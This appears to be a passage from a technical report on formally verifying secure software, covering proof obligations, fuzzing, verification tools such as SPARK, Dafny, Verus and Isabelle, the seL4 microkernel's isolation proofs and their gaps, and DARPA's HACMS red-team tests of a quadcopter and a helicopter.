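The other problem is that computers store whole numbers in a limited range. Suppose the programmer stores i in a single byte, which can hold 0 to 255. With L = 256, adding one to 255 may give 0, and the loop never ends. A test would reveal this only if it used a message of exactly 256 bytes. A verification tool can generate another obligation, that i + 1 fits in the space set aside for i, and find that it fails at i = 255. *Frama-C WP Tutorial* (Prevosto, 2014) lists arithmetic overflow among the errors Frama-C can rule out, along with invalid memory accesses and division by zero.

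A failed obligation does not always mean a bug in the code. If the engineer deleted the invariant from the repaired routine, a tool might have no information about i inside the loop except that it is less than L. If i can be negative, the solver could then report i = −1, although the program never reaches that value. The engineer would need a better invariant, not another check. In a realistic example from AdaCore's guide, GNATprove warned that an array index might be out of range in a correct search routine. The warning disappeared when the programmer added an invariant saying that both ends of the search range stay inside the array. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the tool checks its counterexamples by default and shows only those that point to a problem in the code or the contracts. An engineer still has to trace each one to find out whether the code or the contract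 is at fault.

### What testing would have found

A 16-byte message has 2¹²⁸ possible values. At a billion tests a second, trying all of them would take about 10²² years.

That figure overstates the advantage of proof over testing, however. The routine treats every byte value alike, so a tester who knew that could ignore the contents and try every combination of L and R. With two-byte numbers there are about 4.3 billion combinations, which a fast computer could try. But no practical number of tests could show that the routine treats every value alike. If someone had added a line that misbehaved only when the message was one particular 16-byte key, the tester would almost certainly miss it.

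Fuzzing, or testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, would probably have found the missing check against R. In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Böck (2015) fuzzed the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. He used a general-purpose fuzzer with no information about the faulty feature, and a memory checker that stops the program when it reads outside a block. The fuzzer triggered the flaw after about six hours. Böck admits that the fuzzer was barely known and harder to use when Heartbleed came to light, but notes that a security company, Codenomicon, reportedly discovered the flaw by fuzzing.

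In his output, the memory checker reported an error because the code tried to read 32,768 bytes from a block of 17,736. If the attacker had asked for 10,000 bytes, the read would have stayed inside the block and returned old data, and the checker would have reported nothing. The read obligation above is stricter because it compares i with the number of bytes that arrived, not with the size of the block.

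Fuzzers are worse at finding flaws that depend on one exact value, a huge input or a long run. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives an example of each:

- A small web server divided by zero when a field in the request was exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran the faulty function 1,910 times without hitting that value.
- A flaw in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, needed an input of more than two gigabytes. Many fuzzers limit inputs to something like one megabyte.
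- A counter in the PDF library Poppler overflowed after 2³² increases. The demonstration took 12 hours, and fuzzers typically allow each run a few thousandths of a second.

The web server bug is much easier to find with a solver. The solver has to check that 4,312 minus the field is not zero, and solving a simple equation gives the counterexample. A proof about a counter also takes no longer when the counter has to reach four billion. But a proof covers only the code that somebody set out to prove, while a fuzzer can start on a large program in an afternoon. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, an account of a verified component at Amazon Web Services, Saidi calls testing and verification complementary, partly because tests cover areas that nobody has verified yet.

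### From memory safety to functional correctness

Here is another memory-safe version of the routine:

```
copy(in, R, L, out):
    return OK
```

It reads nothing and writes nothing, so it has no obligations that could fail. It is also useless. To exclude it, the engineer has to replace the postcondition "true" with one that describes the result:

- If L ≤ R and L ≤ 256, the routine returns OK. For every k from 0 to L − 1, `out[k]` equals the value that `in[k]` had at the start, and the rest of `out` is unchanged.
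- Otherwise the routine returns ERROR and `out` is unchanged.

This makes the specification one of functional correctness, and each part of it rules out a faulty routine. Without the words "at the start", a routine could satisfy the specification by filling both blocks with zeros, since they would then match. If the postcondition covered only the case where the routine returns OK, a routine that rejected every message would satisfy it.

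The repaired code meets the new postcondition. If a check fails, the routine returns before it writes anything. If both checks pass, the exit obligation shows that the routine has copied the first L bytes. Proving that the rest of `out` is unchanged requires one more clause in the invariant, that the loop has not touched positions i and above. AdaCore warns that programmers often forget such clauses because they seem obvious. GNATprove can infer this one, since the loop writes only at position i.

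Proving memory safety requires little specification, because memory safety means nearly the same thing for every program and tools generate the proof obligations from the code. Proving functional correctness takes more work, but it also catches logic errors and can establish memory safety as well. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) describes memory safety as a corollary of the Amazon Web Services team's proof of functional correctness, because the team's method also requires that the program never fail while running.

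Some programs have no obvious functional specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of the formal methods company Galois, argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit formal specification because they have clear boundaries and people agree on what they should do. Nobody has a formal specification of a web browser, and Dodds doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent one. He suggests that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". The message-copy routine is easy to specify. For a mission-planning application with hundreds of screens, it would be wiser to prove memory safety everywhere and functional correctness only for the parts that somebody can describe exactly.

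Even a precise specification can be the wrong one. Fedorin (2026) points out in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether the specification is right is a separate matter from whether the code meets it.

### Contracts between routines

Large programs consist of routines that call each other, and contracts keep the proof manageable. Suppose another routine sends the copied message back, as OpenSSL's heartbeat feature did:

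```
reply(in, R, L, out):
    if copy(in, R, L, out) == OK:
        send(out, L)
```

The tool verifies `reply` using only the specification of `copy`, not its code. It requires a proof that the precondition of `copy` is true at the call, and then it assumes the postcondition. If `reply` must send only bytes from the current message, the full postcondition is enough to prove that it does. With the postcondition "true", the proof would fail even if the code of `copy` were correct, because that postcondition doesn't rule out that `out` still contains the previous customer's data.

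AdaCore gives a smaller example of the same problem. A function doubles a number, but its contract specifies only that the result lies between −20 and 20. The tool can't prove that a caller doubles its input, even though the caller does, and recommends completing the function's postcondition.

Engineers accept this extra writing because it greatly reduces the number of cases to check. If a program runs 30 routines one after another, and each can take two paths, there are about a billion combined paths. With contracts, the tool checks the two paths of each routine separately, 60 in all. Contracts also let people work in parallel. AdaCore's *Proof of Functional Correctness* notes that an engineer can verify a caller before anyone has written the body of the routine it calls. Hoare noted in his 1969 paper that contracts also help with maintenance, because a programmer can safely replace one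 routine with another that meets the same contract. But changing a contract may break the proofs of every routine that relies on it.

AWS (2026) used this approach for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Saidi and Mulligan describe. The engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart when they share a physical computer. Its specification has a precondition and a postcondition for each hypercall, a request that other software makes to the engine. The engineers proved each module separately and then combined the results.

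### Refinement from a model to the code

A contract describes one routine, but many security requirements, such as "No message ever changes another user's inbox", concern the whole system. Proving this requirement directly in terms of byte positions and loop counters would be tedious, so engineers first write an abstract model. In a model of a mail system, a message is a sequence of bytes and each user has a list of messages. Receiving a message either adds it to one list or changes nothing. The model has no buffers or loops, so the requirement takes only a few lines to prove.

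The engineers then prove that the code refines the model, which means that the code does only what the model permits. They begin by defining when a state of the code represents a state of the model. For example, the first L bytes of `out` might represent the newest message in a list. The proof obligation is roughly this:

if a state of the code represents a state of the model, and the code takes a step, then the model permits a step (or no change) whose result represents the code's new state.

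Here a call to `copy` that returns OK corresponds to adding a message, and one that returns ERROR corresponds to no change. If the obligation holds for every operation and the starting states correspond, the code can never reach a state that the model rules out, so the requirement about inboxes holds for the code too.

For a large system, engineers can put a detailed design between the model and the code and prove each stage against the one above it. The developers of the seL4 microkernel used refinement to connect its C code to an abstract specification. The method takes a lot of work, because someone has to write and maintain the model as well as the code. It makes sense when the important requirement concerns the whole system, or when outside reviewers need something much shorter than the code to read.

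Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. Suppose the model allows the unused bytes of a reply to have any value. Code that fills them with zeros and code that fills them with another customer's password both refine the model. Engineers can avoid this by removing that freedom from the model or by proving confidentiality separately, as Mulligan's team did. Roughly, they proved that if two runs differ only in one customer's private data, nobody else can tell the runs apart, except through information that the customer's machine is allowed to release.

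### Choosing between a solver and an interactive prover

A solver is enough for the message-copy routine because its proof obligations involve only whole numbers, comparisons and array positions. Solvers can also handle more than this. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) gives a small example in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, in which the solver proves without help that no even number above two is prime.

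In the Dafny project's 2025 account of its own tools, researchers removed every human annotation from 326 programs written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The solver Z3 still proved 243 of them, or about 75%. The programs were stand-alone files from GitHub, so a large system would probably need more human help.

Even a tiny program can need a hint from the programmer before it can be proved correct. Another example in the same account computes the whole-number square root *r* of a number *N*, and the contract requires *r*² ≤ *N* < (*r* + 1)². The loop adds one to *r* until (*r* + 1)² is greater than *N*, so the right-hand half of the contract follows directly from the loop's exit condition. The solver doesn't infer that the left-hand half stays true throughout the loop. When the programmer adds *r*² ≤ *N* as an invariant, the proof succeeds.

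Sometimes no invariant is enough. According to AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, GNATprove may fail to prove true statements about floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions. The engineer can then tell the tool to assume the missing fact, but the tool does not check the assumption, and a false one can undermine the proof. The engineer can also justify an unproved check in writing. In a sample report from AdaCore, provers and simpler analyses dealt with 2,006 of 2,025 checks, and a person justified the other 19. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of the chip company's published process for SPARK, accepts a unit only if GNATprove reports no errors, warnings or unproved checks.

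An interactive prover is worth the effort when a requirement needs a more expressive logic than a solver can handle. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* describes a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how much of it a machine can automate. Powerful automatic provers exist for simpler logics, which can state that every prime above two is odd. Higher-order logic can also make statements about all sets of numbers or all functions, but full automation is not available for it, so a person has to guide the proof. The confidentiality theorem is hard to express as an ordinary contract because it compares two runs of the program, and a contract describes only one.

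The logic also has to suit the kind of program. Separation logic has a built-in way to express that two pieces of code use different parts of memory, which covers conditions like the one about overlap in P. Mulligan's team built separation logic on top of Isabelle. Temporal logic describes the order of events and can express requirements such as "every accepted message eventually gets a reply", which a postcondition for `copy` could not.

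Engineers in 2025 and 2026 had several mature tools to choose from:

| Tool | What it verifies | Who finds the proof | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | A restricted form of the Ada language | Mostly solvers | It has a long industrial record and detailed guidance | Few programmers know Ada |
| Frama-C | C code with annotations | Mostly solvers | Teams can keep working in C | Engineers must state which pieces of memory may overlap |
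| Dafny | Programs in its own language | Mostly a solver | The language was designed around contracts | Programmers have to adopt a new language |
| Verus | A large subset of Rust | Mostly a solver | It verifies the code that will run | It doesn't support every feature of Rust |
| Isabelle | A model of the program | A person, with strong automation | It can express requirements about whole systems | Someone must model the programming language first |
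| Rocq and Lean | A model, or a program written in the tool | A person, with partial automation | Types can include values, such as the length of a message | Users need to learn an unfamiliar kind of logic |

With Verus, engineers write the contracts and hints in the same file as the Rust program. The compiler leaves them out of the compiled program, so they don't slow it down. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) gives this and not having to translate the code into another language as reasons for choosing Verus for a program that solves optimisation problems. Verus can also handle larger programs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of test problems for verifying Rust systems, cites Atmosphere, an operating-system kernel that Chen and colleagues verified with Verus and presented in 2025.

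The CompCert compiler was verified with Rocq, formerly called Coq, and its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. In Rocq or Lean, a programmer could define a type for messages of exactly L bytes. A version of `copy` that treated 19 bytes as a 20-byte message would then fail the type check.

The Nitro Isolation Engine shows how much work an interactive proof takes on an industrial scale. When Amazon announced it in December 2025, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines. Isabelle could check a proof of roughly that size in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, so rerunning it after a change was quick, though writing it took much longer. By 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the total at about 330,000 lines. The proofs covered the main operations for managing virtual machines but not yet the handling of some devices and interrupts. The team also had to define a restricted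 version of Rust inside Isabelle before proving anything about the code, and the results depend on that definition being accurate.

Besides Isabelle, the same team used Kani, an automatic model checker for Rust, in its routine engineering. For the locks that stop two processors from changing the same data at once, it used Verus and Iris, a framework for separation logic. A contractor with less experience could reasonably start with a solver-based tool on the code it intends to ship, and bring in a specialist only for requirements that the tool's contracts can't express or that its solver repeatedly fails to prove.

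## Isolate critical code and test the isolation by attack

Even with good tools, the HACMS engineers could not have proved all of a helicopter's software correct. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which handles messages from the ground and runs a camera, had 87,000 lines of its own code. The computer also ran Linux, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. In *seL4* (2026), an overview of the microkernel he helped create, Heiser writes that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. The proof of seL4's 8,500 lines took 11 person-years. If specifications grew in step with code, proving 87,000 lines would take about 105 times as much work, or more than 1,100 person-years, excluding Linux.

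Engineers can get around this by proving much less of the code. They put the few functions that must not fail into a partition, a part of the system that can affect other parts only through permitted channels. The camera software goes into another partition, unproved. Then they prove that the program separating the partitions works correctly. An attacker who takes over the camera software can ruin the pictures but can't steer the helicopter.

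The program that keeps components apart is usually a microkernel. It controls memory, processor time and communication between them. Device drivers and file systems, which most operating systems keep in the privileged core, run outside the microkernel as ordinary programs. A small core has fewer places for bugs, but that alone doesn't make it safe. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels.

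### How seL4 keeps programs apart

On seL4, a program needs a capability to use anything outside its own memory. A capability is an unforgeable permission that refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, and grants specific rights over it, such as reading or sending.

Programs can't forge capabilities because the kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a table in its own memory. A program can only refer to a capability by its position in the table. If the camera software asks to send a message using position 7, the kernel looks up that position in the camera software's table, checks that it contains a channel and the right to send, and delivers the message. If the position is empty, the request fails. The camera software can try every position, but it can't write to the table, so it can't give itself a new permission.

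Most operating systems instead keep a list of who may use each object and check the identity of the program requesting access. This allows an attack called the confused deputy, in which an unprivileged program asks a privileged printing service to save its output over a protected file. The operating system allows the write because it comes from the service. On seL4, the program would have to give the service a capability for the file, which the program doesn't have.

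The kernel controls access to memory in a similar way. The processor translates every address a program uses through a set of tables, and it blocks any address the tables don't list. Only the kernel can change the tables, and it adds a block of memory only for a program that presents a capability for that block. Two partitions with no block in common can't read or overwrite each other's data. The kernel also never allocates memory for its own use while it runs. At start-up it hands all the free memory to the first program, which divides it up, and any program that creates a channel or thread has to supply the memory for it. One partition therefore can't use up kernel memory that the others need.

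To let two partitions communicate, the engineer gives a program in one the capability to send on a channel and a program in the other the capability to receive, or gives both programs a capability for the same block of memory. To run old software, the engineer can put a whole Linux system in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 treats like any other program. Administrator rights inside that Linux system give no extra rights over seL4.

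Processor time also needs a limit, because a program that never pauses could delay the flight controls. A newer version of seL4, for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, lets engineers set this limit. They might allow a network driver 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves at least 80% of processor time for everything else.

### What the seL4 proofs cover and what they cost

The central proof, which the team finished on 29 July 2009, is of functional correctness: the C code does what its specification describes "and nothing more", as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by the research group that built seL4, puts it. But a correct kernel could still have a specification that lets one partition read another's passwords, so the team proved more about the specification itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of HACMS by seL4's developers,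 there are three main results:

- Authority confinement. Engineers write an access policy that lists what each partition may do to the others. However the system runs, no partition ever gains more authority than the policy gives it.
- Integrity. No partition can change data that the policy doesn't let it change.
- Confidentiality. No partition can learn anything about another's data or activity unless the policy allows it. The result does not cover timing, so a partition might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

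Integrity has the form:

for every partition *p* and every piece of data *x*, if *p* takes a step and *x* changes, then the policy allows *p* to change *x*.

The statement holds whatever code *p* runs, including new code written by an attacker. Isolation can therefore protect a system from unproved software without anyone having to predict the attack.

One more layer connects the C code to the machine code that the processor runs. The developers compile the C code with GCC, an ordinary compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably some bugs. A separate tool proves that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code, so the developers don't have to rely on GCC being correct.

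The 2009 proof of seL4 ran to about 200,000 lines. The team spent 11 person-years on the proof itself and nine more on reusable methods and tools. Over the full 20 person-years, each person verified about 425 lines of C a year, or two per working day. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines as developers added features and support for more processors. Heiser argues that the work took no more effort than conventional high-assurance code, which comes with no guarantee, but concedes that it makes sense only for software that many systems will reuse. A contractor who adopts seL4 gets the proofs free, since the code and proofs are open source.

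### Which processors have which proofs

The kernel works differently on each type of processor, so each type needs its own proofs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. The entry for RISC-V machine code comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Version of seL4 | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C | Can host virtual machines |
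|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time limits | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core, so they do not cover designs that run one copy of seL4 on several cores.

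64-bit Arm is the obvious choice for isolating old software, because it is the only version of the kernel that both can host a virtual machine and has the security proofs. Its integrity proof dates from April 2025. On x86 hardware, the kernel's code meets its specification, but there is no proof that the specification keeps partitions apart.

### What the proofs leave out

Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in practice. For seL4 it includes the processor, the start-up code, and a small amount of hand-written assembly language. Devices are another gap, because many can write to memory directly, bypassing the tables that confine programs. If the camera partition controls such a device, it could use the device to overwrite the flight software. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict each device to certain blocks of memory, and engineers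 should use one where it exists, but none of the verified versions of seL4 covers it.

These gaps have contained real flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, describes three with security consequences:

- On 32-bit Arm, a program with certain capabilities could crash the kernel by asking it to tidy the processor's cache for memory that was no longer in use. Every earlier release had this flaw, including the verified versions, because the proofs assume that cache operations work. Systems built with the project's standard tools don't give programs the capabilities they would need.
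- On Arm versions that host virtual machines, one program could sometimes overwrite a processor register that another program was using. This also affected verified versions, because the proofs assume that the kernel switches correctly between programs.
- On 64-bit x86, a malicious virtual machine and the program supervising it could together run their own code inside the kernel. No proof covered that configuration.

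The x86 flaw would have let an attacker escape from a partition and take over the whole computer, which isolation is supposed to prevent. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Anthropic reported some of the problems.

None of the three flaws was in code that a proof covered, just as the bugs Csmith found in CompCert were all in unproved parts. That is good evidence for the proofs, but also a reason to be careful about the word "verified" in marketing. June Andronick, who leads Proofcraft, warns in the slides for *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people who download seL4 don't necessarily get a verified kernel, and that even a verified kernel doesn't guarantee a system that enforces isolation.

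### Checking the connections between partitions

The seL4 kernel enforces whatever policy the engineers give it. If they mistakenly connect the camera to the flight controls, seL4 will allow that connection and its proofs will still hold, so someone also has to check the design.

The quadcopter in HACMS had a flight computer, which controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground. In simplified form, the mission computer's software looked like this:

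```
ground station -- radio link -- crypto component -- bus driver -- flight computer
                                      |
                              Linux (camera, WiFi)
```

The crypto component decrypts incoming messages and forwards only those that come from an authorised ground station. Every route from the radio or Linux to the flight computer passes through it. If the kernel blocks all other routes, keeping unauthorised commands from the flight computer depends on this one small component, not on the radio software, camera software or Linux. An attacker who controls the radio link can inject or alter packets, but the crypto component will reject them.

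A real system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so engineers can't set them up by hand. In HACMS they described the components and connections in a tool called CAmkES, which generated the detailed settings and a proof that those settings allow the same connections as the description. Another proof covered a precise model of the program that applies the settings at start-up, but not the program's actual code.

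Large projects also need to describe the hardware and the timing. The HACMS engineers used the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) to record processors, data buses, programs and the connections between them. DARPA's *Formal Methods Examples* explains that an AADL model leaves out the code inside each component, which keeps the model small enough to analyse. Cofer and colleagues built two tools to check such models.

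The first, AGREE, applies contracts like those between routines to whole components and their behaviour over time. It tries to prove the contract of the whole system from the contracts of its parts. For the quadcopter, the crypto component's contract might guarantee that it forwards only authenticated messages, and the bus driver's contract might assume that it receives nothing else. If an engineer later connected Linux directly to the driver, AGREE could no longer prove that assumption and would produce a counterexample showing how an unauthenticated message gets through. On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check the rules that decide which of several ground stations may set a course and which may only control a camera. AGREE does not check that the smallest components meet their contracts, so engineers have to establish that by other proofs or by testing.

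The second tool, Resolute, builds an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property. The claim "the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station" requires that the encryption is sound and that every command passes through decryption before anything executes it. Resolute checks the second requirement by tracing each path through the model, and repeats the check whenever the model changes. Evidence that the encryption is sound has to come from elsewhere.

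DARPA developed this approach further in its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme. Mills and colleagues recommend that the Army use CASE tools to design resilience into a system from the start. A CASE team at Collins Aerospace, the successor to the company where Cofer worked, kept AADL, AGREE and Resolute and added commands that change the model, for example by putting a filter on a connection that carries untrusted data. The engineer can then rerun the checks on the new design.

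A checked model is useful only if the aircraft's software matches it. In HACMS, a tool called Trusted Build generated the configuration and connecting code from the AADL model, so nobody had to copy the design by hand. Most of the tool was unverified. The seL4 developers also admit that the link between the high-level security analysis and their theorems was informal, so no single proof covered everything from the design to the running aircraft.

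In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan argues that a system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved. AGREE addresses part of this problem because it can find incompatible contracts, though it can't find missing requirements.

### Retrofitting an existing system

The seL4 developers describe the conversion of the helicopter's mission computer in four steps, which they compare to strengthening an old building against earthquakes:

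1. Run the entire existing system, including Linux, in one virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security, but it makes the next step possible.
2. Split the system into several virtual machines, following its existing structure where possible, and connect them with as few and as narrow channels as they need.
3. Rewrite the most important parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
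4. Judge the security of the whole from the isolation and from the quality of each part.

The second step requires a compromise because more partitions confine an attacker more tightly but cost more to build and increase the time spent passing messages. In the developers' simplified account, Boeing's engineers rewrote the communications, encryption and mission management and left the camera in a Linux virtual machine, expecting it to have vulnerabilities. The worst an attacker in the camera partition could do to the rest of the system was send false image data, so the mission manager had to check that data before using it.

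Boeing kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, on the flight computer because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. That argument fails if an attacker can reach the flight computer another way, such as through a separate maintenance port.

Isolating critical code works well for requirements that the system's architecture can enforce, such as keeping camera software away from the controls. It helps less when security depends on the behavior of many large components. For example, if an aircraft uses a 200,000-line program to pick its targets, isolating that program does not ensure that it picks the right ones.

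Adopting seL4 is also hard because it has no file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language" of operating systems and says most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university. He expects newer systems built on seL4 to make adoption easier. A second-year student wrote a network driver for one of them, LionsOS, in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. Adoption is already feasible, since carmaker NIO has sold cars with seL4 since 2024 and some American national security systems use it.

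### The HACMS experiment

HACMS tested these ideas on real vehicles. Fisher and colleagues describe a program of three 18-month phases. DARPA hired security experts, called a red team, to test the vehicles by attacking them at the start and after each phase. The researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter that everyone could examine, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Little Bird.

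Under the threat model, the attackers had complete knowledge of the system but no physical access to it. They had the source code, the design documents and the results of the researchers' analyses. They also attended design meetings, according to Fisher's one-page summary, *DARPA's HACMS Program*. They had six weeks for the first assessment.

The red team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. DARPA says Boeing's engineers were confident that the original helicopter was immune to such attacks. The red team broke into it within an hour, through configuration mistakes and memory errors in other companies' components, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

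The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. DARPA says they rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language from Galois that produces memory-safe C. The team proved three properties of the new system:

- It was memory-safe.
- It dropped any message that was malformed or not authenticated.
- Any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually reach the motor controller.

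At the end of the first phase the red team spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed.

For the second phase, the researchers added a mission computer with seL4 and two partitions. One contained the critical software, and the other ran Linux and the camera application. After the red team had again failed to break in from outside, DARPA gave them administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. They destroyed the camera application, in one test while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either vehicle.

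In the third phase, the attacks came from people and parts that the crew would normally trust. A maintenance device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket injected a virus, and camera software that was malicious when delivered tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. This happened in flight, so someone on board had to be ready to take over. The attacks compromised some subsystems but not the safe operation of the aircraft.

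| Test | Vehicle | Attackers' starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | Both | Outside | Took control of both |
| End of first phase | Quadcopter | Outside | Failed |
| End of second phase | Both | Outside, then administrator rights in the Linux partition | Destroyed the camera application only |
| End of third phase | Helicopter, in flight | A USB device and malicious camera software | Compromised some subsystems but did not endanger the flight |
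| DEF CON, 2021 | Quadcopter | Hackers at a public conference | Failed |

In the DEF CON test, a challenge called "steal this drone", DARPA let people at the hacking conference attack the quadcopter. According to a slide by Heiser (2022), the challenge took place in August 2021 and the system defeated every attack. DARPA has also applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, and in a later programme the Army tested related methods on a light vehicle, the MRZR.

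### When the tests took place

DARPA dates the demonstration to 2016, while Mills and colleagues give both 2016 and "circa 2017." The seL4 developers say the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, and that the red team had broken into the original version in 2013. Their description of the flight matches Fisher and colleagues' account of the attacks at the end of the third phase.

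The red team attacked the helicopter in flight in February 2017. The second phase, when the team first had a foothold in the Linux partition, ended 18 months earlier, in about August 2015. The year 2016 falls between these two tests, so it is probably a loose date for the programme as a whole.

The accounts also differ on who was on board. DARPA writes that two test pilots risked their lives, but the seL4 developers mention one safety pilot, who didn't touch the controls during the flight. Cofer and colleagues add that the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over, which made the test less dangerous than DARPA suggests.

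### What the failed attacks can show

Attackers failed four times after the first rewrite, counting each phase and DEF CON as one attempt. An attacker with an even chance of success each time would fail all four about one time in 16. Even that figure overstates the evidence for the system's security, because the same red team made three of the attempts and the system changed between them. The accounts of DEF CON don't include how many people tried or how long they had. A buyer can learn little from DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked the system "to this day" without knowing who has tried.

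The seL4 developers never relied on the attacks alone. They rely on proofs to cover the attacks nobody tried, and on the red team to find assumptions the researchers missed. This approach is sound wherever a proof applies, but DARPA goes too far when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. After the helicopter's 2017 flight, the developers listed security proofs only for a 32-bit Arm version of seL4. Both aircraft ran Linux in a virtual machine, and the version of seL4 that could host virtual machines had a proof of functional correctness but not of integrity. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, which was not on the list. The attackers did stay in their partition, but the evidence for that comes from the test rather than from a proof about the software on the aircraft.

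The researchers also excluded several kinds of attack:

- Jamming the radio, or flooding it with messages.
- Taking over the identity of an authorised operator, who may order the aircraft to do anything, including crash.
- Guessing or breaking the encryption keys.
- Exploiting faults in the hardware.

False satellite navigation signals appear neither among these exclusions nor among the reported attacks. In the third phase, the team gave both aircraft a geofence, verified software that stops an aircraft from leaving a set area. A geofence depends on the aircraft's reported position, so if a false signal shifts that position by ten kilometres, the software can work correctly and still let the aircraft leave. None of the three properties proved for the quadcopter would prevent this.

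Fisher and colleagues defend the narrow scope by arguing that a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once, while physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources. Cofer and colleagues point out that nobody can stop an enemy from using the radio spectrum, so they specified what the aircraft should do when it loses contact. Both are reasonable choices for a research programme. However, an enemy will jam a battlefield drone before a hacker with its source code attacks it, and a stolen login would work as well against the drone as it did against Maersk.

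It is also hard to tell which change made the quadcopter more secure. Between the first test and the second, the researchers gave it a new processor, a memory-safe language, a new operating system and authenticated communications. They also left some features unfinished, including about a fifth of its waypoint navigation. One of the first successful attacks hijacked unencrypted communications, and ordinary encryption would have stopped it without any formal proof.

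The phases partly separate the effect of isolation from the effects of the rewrite and authentication. On the quadcopter, seL4 and its partitions were added only in the second phase, so the first-phase result must come from the rewrite and authentication. The attack from inside the Linux partition mostly tests isolation, because the attackers had already been given access. But the software on the other side of the channel was also new and memory-safe, so a malformed message that might have broken the old code would have failed for reasons unrelated to seL4.

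A stronger experiment would have given a second group of engineers the same money and time to secure the quadcopter by conventional means, and had a third group use an unverified microkernel with the same partitions. Nobody knows whether the red team would have found a critical flaw in that microkernel in six weeks. Without those comparisons, HACMS shows that the combined defenses worked against a capable team with unusual access, but not how much of the protection came from proof.

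The defenders can fairly reply that a buyer would adopt the whole package. Boeing's own engineers did most of the helicopter's conversion, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it flew. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service. It found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the formally verified components. Brookings argues more modestly that formal verification can't guarantee perfect security, just as engineers can't guarantee that a skyscraper will stand, but that rigour has given engineers an excellent record.

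The seL4 developers say such systems can now cost less than traditional testing. They may be right for a project that reuses seL4 and isolates most of its old code, but the published accounts of the helicopter don't include the total cost of its conversion.

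## Secure input handling and legacy code

Isolation limits what an attacker can do after taking over old code, but that code still has to read outside input. The Defense Department has a great deal of old code. When DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, a programme to translate C into the memory-safe language Rust, it noted that the department's long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C. For some equipment, nobody has the source code any more, only the binary (the machine code that the processor runs).

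Rewriting everything by hand would cost too much. TRACTOR's manager, Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. At that price, the 87,000 lines written for the Little Bird's mission computer would cost $87 million to replace. A team that inherits an old system can work in this order instead:

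1. List every interface through which data enters, including radios, network ports, USB sockets, sensors, configuration files and updates.
2. Describe exactly which inputs are valid at each one.
3. Replace each parser with one generated from that description. Without source code, put a filter in front of the program.
4. Confine the remaining old code, so that a flaw in it can't reach critical functions.
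5. Patch or translate the old code, starting with the parts that handle outside data.

The first four steps protect against undiscovered flaws and require little knowledge of how the old program works internally. Translation takes longer and can introduce new faults. The list of interfaces has to be complete, though. In the last phase of HACMS, one attack came from a maintenance device plugged into a USB socket, which a team considering only radio links would have missed.

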